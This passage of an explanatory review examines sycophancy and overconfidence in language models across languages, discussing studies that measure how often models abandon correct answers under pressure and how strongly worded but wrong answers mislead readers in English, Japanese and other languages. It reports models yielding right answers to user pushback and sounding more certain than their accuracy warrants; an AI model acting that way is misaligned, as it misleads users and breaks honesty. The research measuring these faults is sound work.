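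Random choice can't explain rates above 50%, however, and Aya, Mistral and Sarvam-M all exceeded 55% in the zero-shot languages. A tendency to repeat words might explain the excess. In the tax example, the agreeing reply repeats the user's words "theft" and "smart people". A model can predict repeated words even in a language it has barely learned, which would raise that reply's average log-probability.

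Shah and colleagues argue that their method isolates a model's preference from its fluency. It avoids garbled answers, but it can't distinguish agreement from incomprehension. Researchers could distinguish the two by adding a second version of each prompt, in which the user states the opposite opinion in similar words. A sycophantic model would switch to the other reply, while one that was guessing or copying would mostly not.

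### Knowing the answer and yielding anyway

Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, developed a way to separate ignorance from deference. They first ask the model a multiple-choice question without any pressure. They then challenge its answer, for example by telling it that most people disagree, and record whether it changes its mind. The two results together place each trial in one of four cells:

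| First answer | Kept under pressure | Changed under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Robust | True sycophancy |
| Wrong | Honest uncertainty | Uninformed deference |

An invented example shows why this matters. A model answers 100 questions in each of two languages and changes 40 answers in both:

| Cell | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 44 | 36 |
| True sycophancy | 36 | 4 |
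| Honest uncertainty | 16 | 24 |
| Uninformed deference | 4 | 36 |
| **Total changed** | **40** | **40** |

In language A, the model knew 80 of 100 answers and gave up 45% of them. In language B, it knew only 40 and gave up 10% of those, but changed 60% of its wrong answers. If it knew 80 answers in B and changed its answers at the same rates as before, it would change only 20 out of 100. More knowledge would not help in A, where the model would change 45 answers even if it knew all 100. A study that reported only the overall rate of changed answers, 40% in both cases, would make the two languages look alike.

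Pokharel and Agrawal tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-5.4 mini in six languages. They used 100 questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA and 100 exam questions from Global MMLU. Every question came with four kinds of pressure: a flat statement that the answer was wrong, other people's disagreement, an expression of doubt, and an emotional appeal.

All three models changed their answers more often when the first answer was wrong. The published shares imply that they changed 64% to 85% of wrong answers and 21% to 64% of right ones, depending on the model and question set. A model that gets more questions wrong in some language will therefore change more answers there, even if it is no more likely to change a right one. Some of these changes are improvements, since 40% to 45% of the trials labelled "uninformed deference" ended with the right answer. This was possible because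 the challenges never suggested a different answer.

The share of right answers that each model gave up isolates deference better:

| Model and questions | English | Spanish | French | Russian | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 51% | 46% | 47% | 53% | 48% | 47% |
| Llama, MMLU | 68% | 69% | 61% | 73% | 61% | 51% |
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 64% | 30% | 46% | 39% | 22% | 10% |
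| Qwen, MMLU | 63% | 40% | 51% | 44% | 32% | 25% |
| GPT, TruthfulQA | 26% | 19% | 24% | 16% | 20% | 23% |
| GPT, MMLU | 25% | 14% | 23% | 22% | 27% | 30% |

Qwen yielded most in English, less in the European languages and least in Chinese and Japanese, as simple carry-over predicts. The difference between English and Japanese is too large to be chance, but Qwen's Chinese developer may have used Chinese preference data that made the model firmer in Chinese. The other two models do not fit the pattern. Llama yielded most in Russian, and GPT yielded most in Japanese on the exam questions. Smaller differences in the table may be noise, because each figure rests on at most 100 questions and the four kinds of pressure reuse the same questions.

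Pokharel and Agrawal asked the models to reason briefly before answering. Reasoning in the question's language lowered true sycophancy by 13 to 33 points, and reasoning in English lowered it by 16 to 34. If a correction learned in English worked only in English, reasoning in English should have helped much more. But all six languages are well resourced, so the correction may already work in them.

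No one has applied the matrix to Khmer or Lao, where it would be most useful. A model that does not understand a question will usually answer it wrongly, so most of its answers would fall in the bottom row. If true sycophancy were rare relative to the number of right answers, that would suggest that the high agreement rates come from ignorance or incomprehension. If the model gave up many of its right answers, a failed correction would be the more likely explanation.

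In *Sounding vs. Being an Expert*, Maraia, Zanzotto and Ranaldi (2026) found that the topics on which a model tends to be sycophantic are the same in English, Spanish and Portuguese. This suggests a common source within each model, which carry-over from English preference tuning would require, but that source could also be pretraining. The overall rates of sycophancy, however, differed between cultural variants of Spanish and Portuguese. Some models also deferred more to a sophisticated tone than to stated credentials, so a translation that changes a prompt's register could change the measured sycophancy.

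### Hedging and confidence in five languages

Languages differ in how much certainty their speakers normally express. Linguistic research has found that Japanese speakers often use hedges such as "I think" and "maybe", while German and Mandarin speakers use more expressions of certainty than English speakers do. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) examines whether models follow these norms and how readers respond.

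The study tested GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1 on about 7,500 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Models seldom express confidence unless asked, so each prompt included ten sample answers, half certain and half uncertain, that used phrases from native speakers. Native speakers rated the strength of GPT-4o's expressions of confidence, and classifiers trained on those ratings labelled Llama's answers.

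The models broadly followed local norms. In GPT-4o's answers, 59% of the Japanese expressions were weak. Strong expressions made up 80% of those in Mandarin and 53% in German, compared with 42% in English. The sample phrases may have helped, since they showed how native speakers express doubt. The experiment therefore shows that models can adapt their wording, but not that they do so in ordinary chats.

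Strong wording was a poor guide to accuracy in every language. The table compares each model's overall error rate, calculated from its reported accuracy, with the error rate among its strongly worded answers. The last column gives the share of strongly worded answers that readers relied on in a separate experiment.

| Language | GPT-4o, all answers wrong | GPT-4o, strong answers wrong | Llama 8B, all answers wrong | Llama 8B, strong answers wrong | Readers relied on strong answers |
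|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 19% | 11% | 41% | 38% | 66% |
| French | 24% | 16% | 63% | 63% | 55% |
| German | 22% | 15% | 77% | 77% | 62% |
| Japanese | 23% | 15% | 69% | 70% | 79% |

Rathi and colleagues define the overconfidence rate as the error rate among strongly worded answers, and report that it is higher outside English. For Llama, however, it is almost the same as the overall error rate in each language. Strong wording was almost no indication of whether Llama was right in any language, and the overconfidence rate differed between languages because accuracy did. As with sycophancy, a lack of knowledge explains part of what looks like a worse habit in other languages.

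In the reader experiment, 45 bilingual people per language saw difficult geography questions, each with the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's". They decided whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up. Each person did this in both English and one other language (French, German or Japanese), so differences between people cannot explain the results.

Participants relied on hedged answers in French and German about as much as in English. They relied on Japanese answers more than on English ones however strongly the answers were worded, even when they began with a hedge. Rathi and colleagues suggest that hedges are so common in Japanese that readers discount them as signs of doubt.

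Rathi and colleagues multiplied the overconfidence rate by readers' reliance to estimate how often a reader would accept a wrong answer that GPT-4o had worded strongly. The estimate was 11.7% in Japanese and 7.5% in English, which shows that extra hedging protects Japanese readers less than the same hedges would protect English readers. Japanese readers may not accept more wrong answers overall, though, because the estimate leaves out how often GPT-4o uses strong wording, which it does less in Japanese.

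### The same stance in different words

The Japanese results complicate the way that word counts identify a habit. If a model hedges as often as Japanese writers do, a frequency comparison finds no excess. Yet readers may still come away more certain than the model's accuracy justifies. A better measure of overconfidence in language $L$ compares the reader's impression with the facts:

$$O_L = \bar{c}_L - a_L$$

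Here $\bar{c}_L$ is the average probability that native readers give to an answer being right, and $a_L$ is the share of answers that are right.

Suppose English preference tuning makes a model sound more confident without making it more accurate. In English, the model drops "I think", and readers' average estimate of the chance that its answer is correct rises from 75% to 85%. In Japanese, it keeps the usual hedge but removes a sentence about what it could not confirm, and readers' estimate also rises by ten percentage points. The added confidence has carried over in full, but someone counting hedges would see a change only in English.

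Rathi and colleagues raise the possibility that English norms of confidence spread to other languages, but they tested only finished chat models. To find out whether English preference tuning has this effect, researchers would need to measure $O_L$ before and after it. Leng and colleagues compared models before and after preference tuning in English, and repeating the comparison with Japanese questions and Japanese readers would be a direct test.
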